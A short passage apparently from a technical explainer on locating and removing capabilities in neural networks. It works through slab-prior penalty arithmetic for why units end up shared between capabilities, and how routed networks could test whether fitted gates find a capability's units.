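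Using fewer units might also make a capability harder to remove selectively. Suppose each included unit has a slab penalty of 5 nats, and a prior inclusion probability of 0.01 adds another 4.6. If one unit can serve both lock picking and grammar, sharing it reduces the total penalty by 9.6 nats. Training will favour sharing unless separate units would improve the fit by more than 9.6 nats, and zeroing a shared unit would damage both capabilities. The prior limits how many units the network uses, but only routing trains it to keep lock picking separate from grammar.

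Researchers could also use routed networks to test inclusion probabilities. In the networks that Roland and colleagues trained, gradually turning a module back on restores the network's ability in that module's subject, so researchers know where much of that capability lies. They could fit gates to every unit without using this knowledge, then check whether the units in the right module receive high inclusion probabilities. Many units in the shared core would probably receive high values too, because the module depends on them. A second fit on general text would help identify these shared units.
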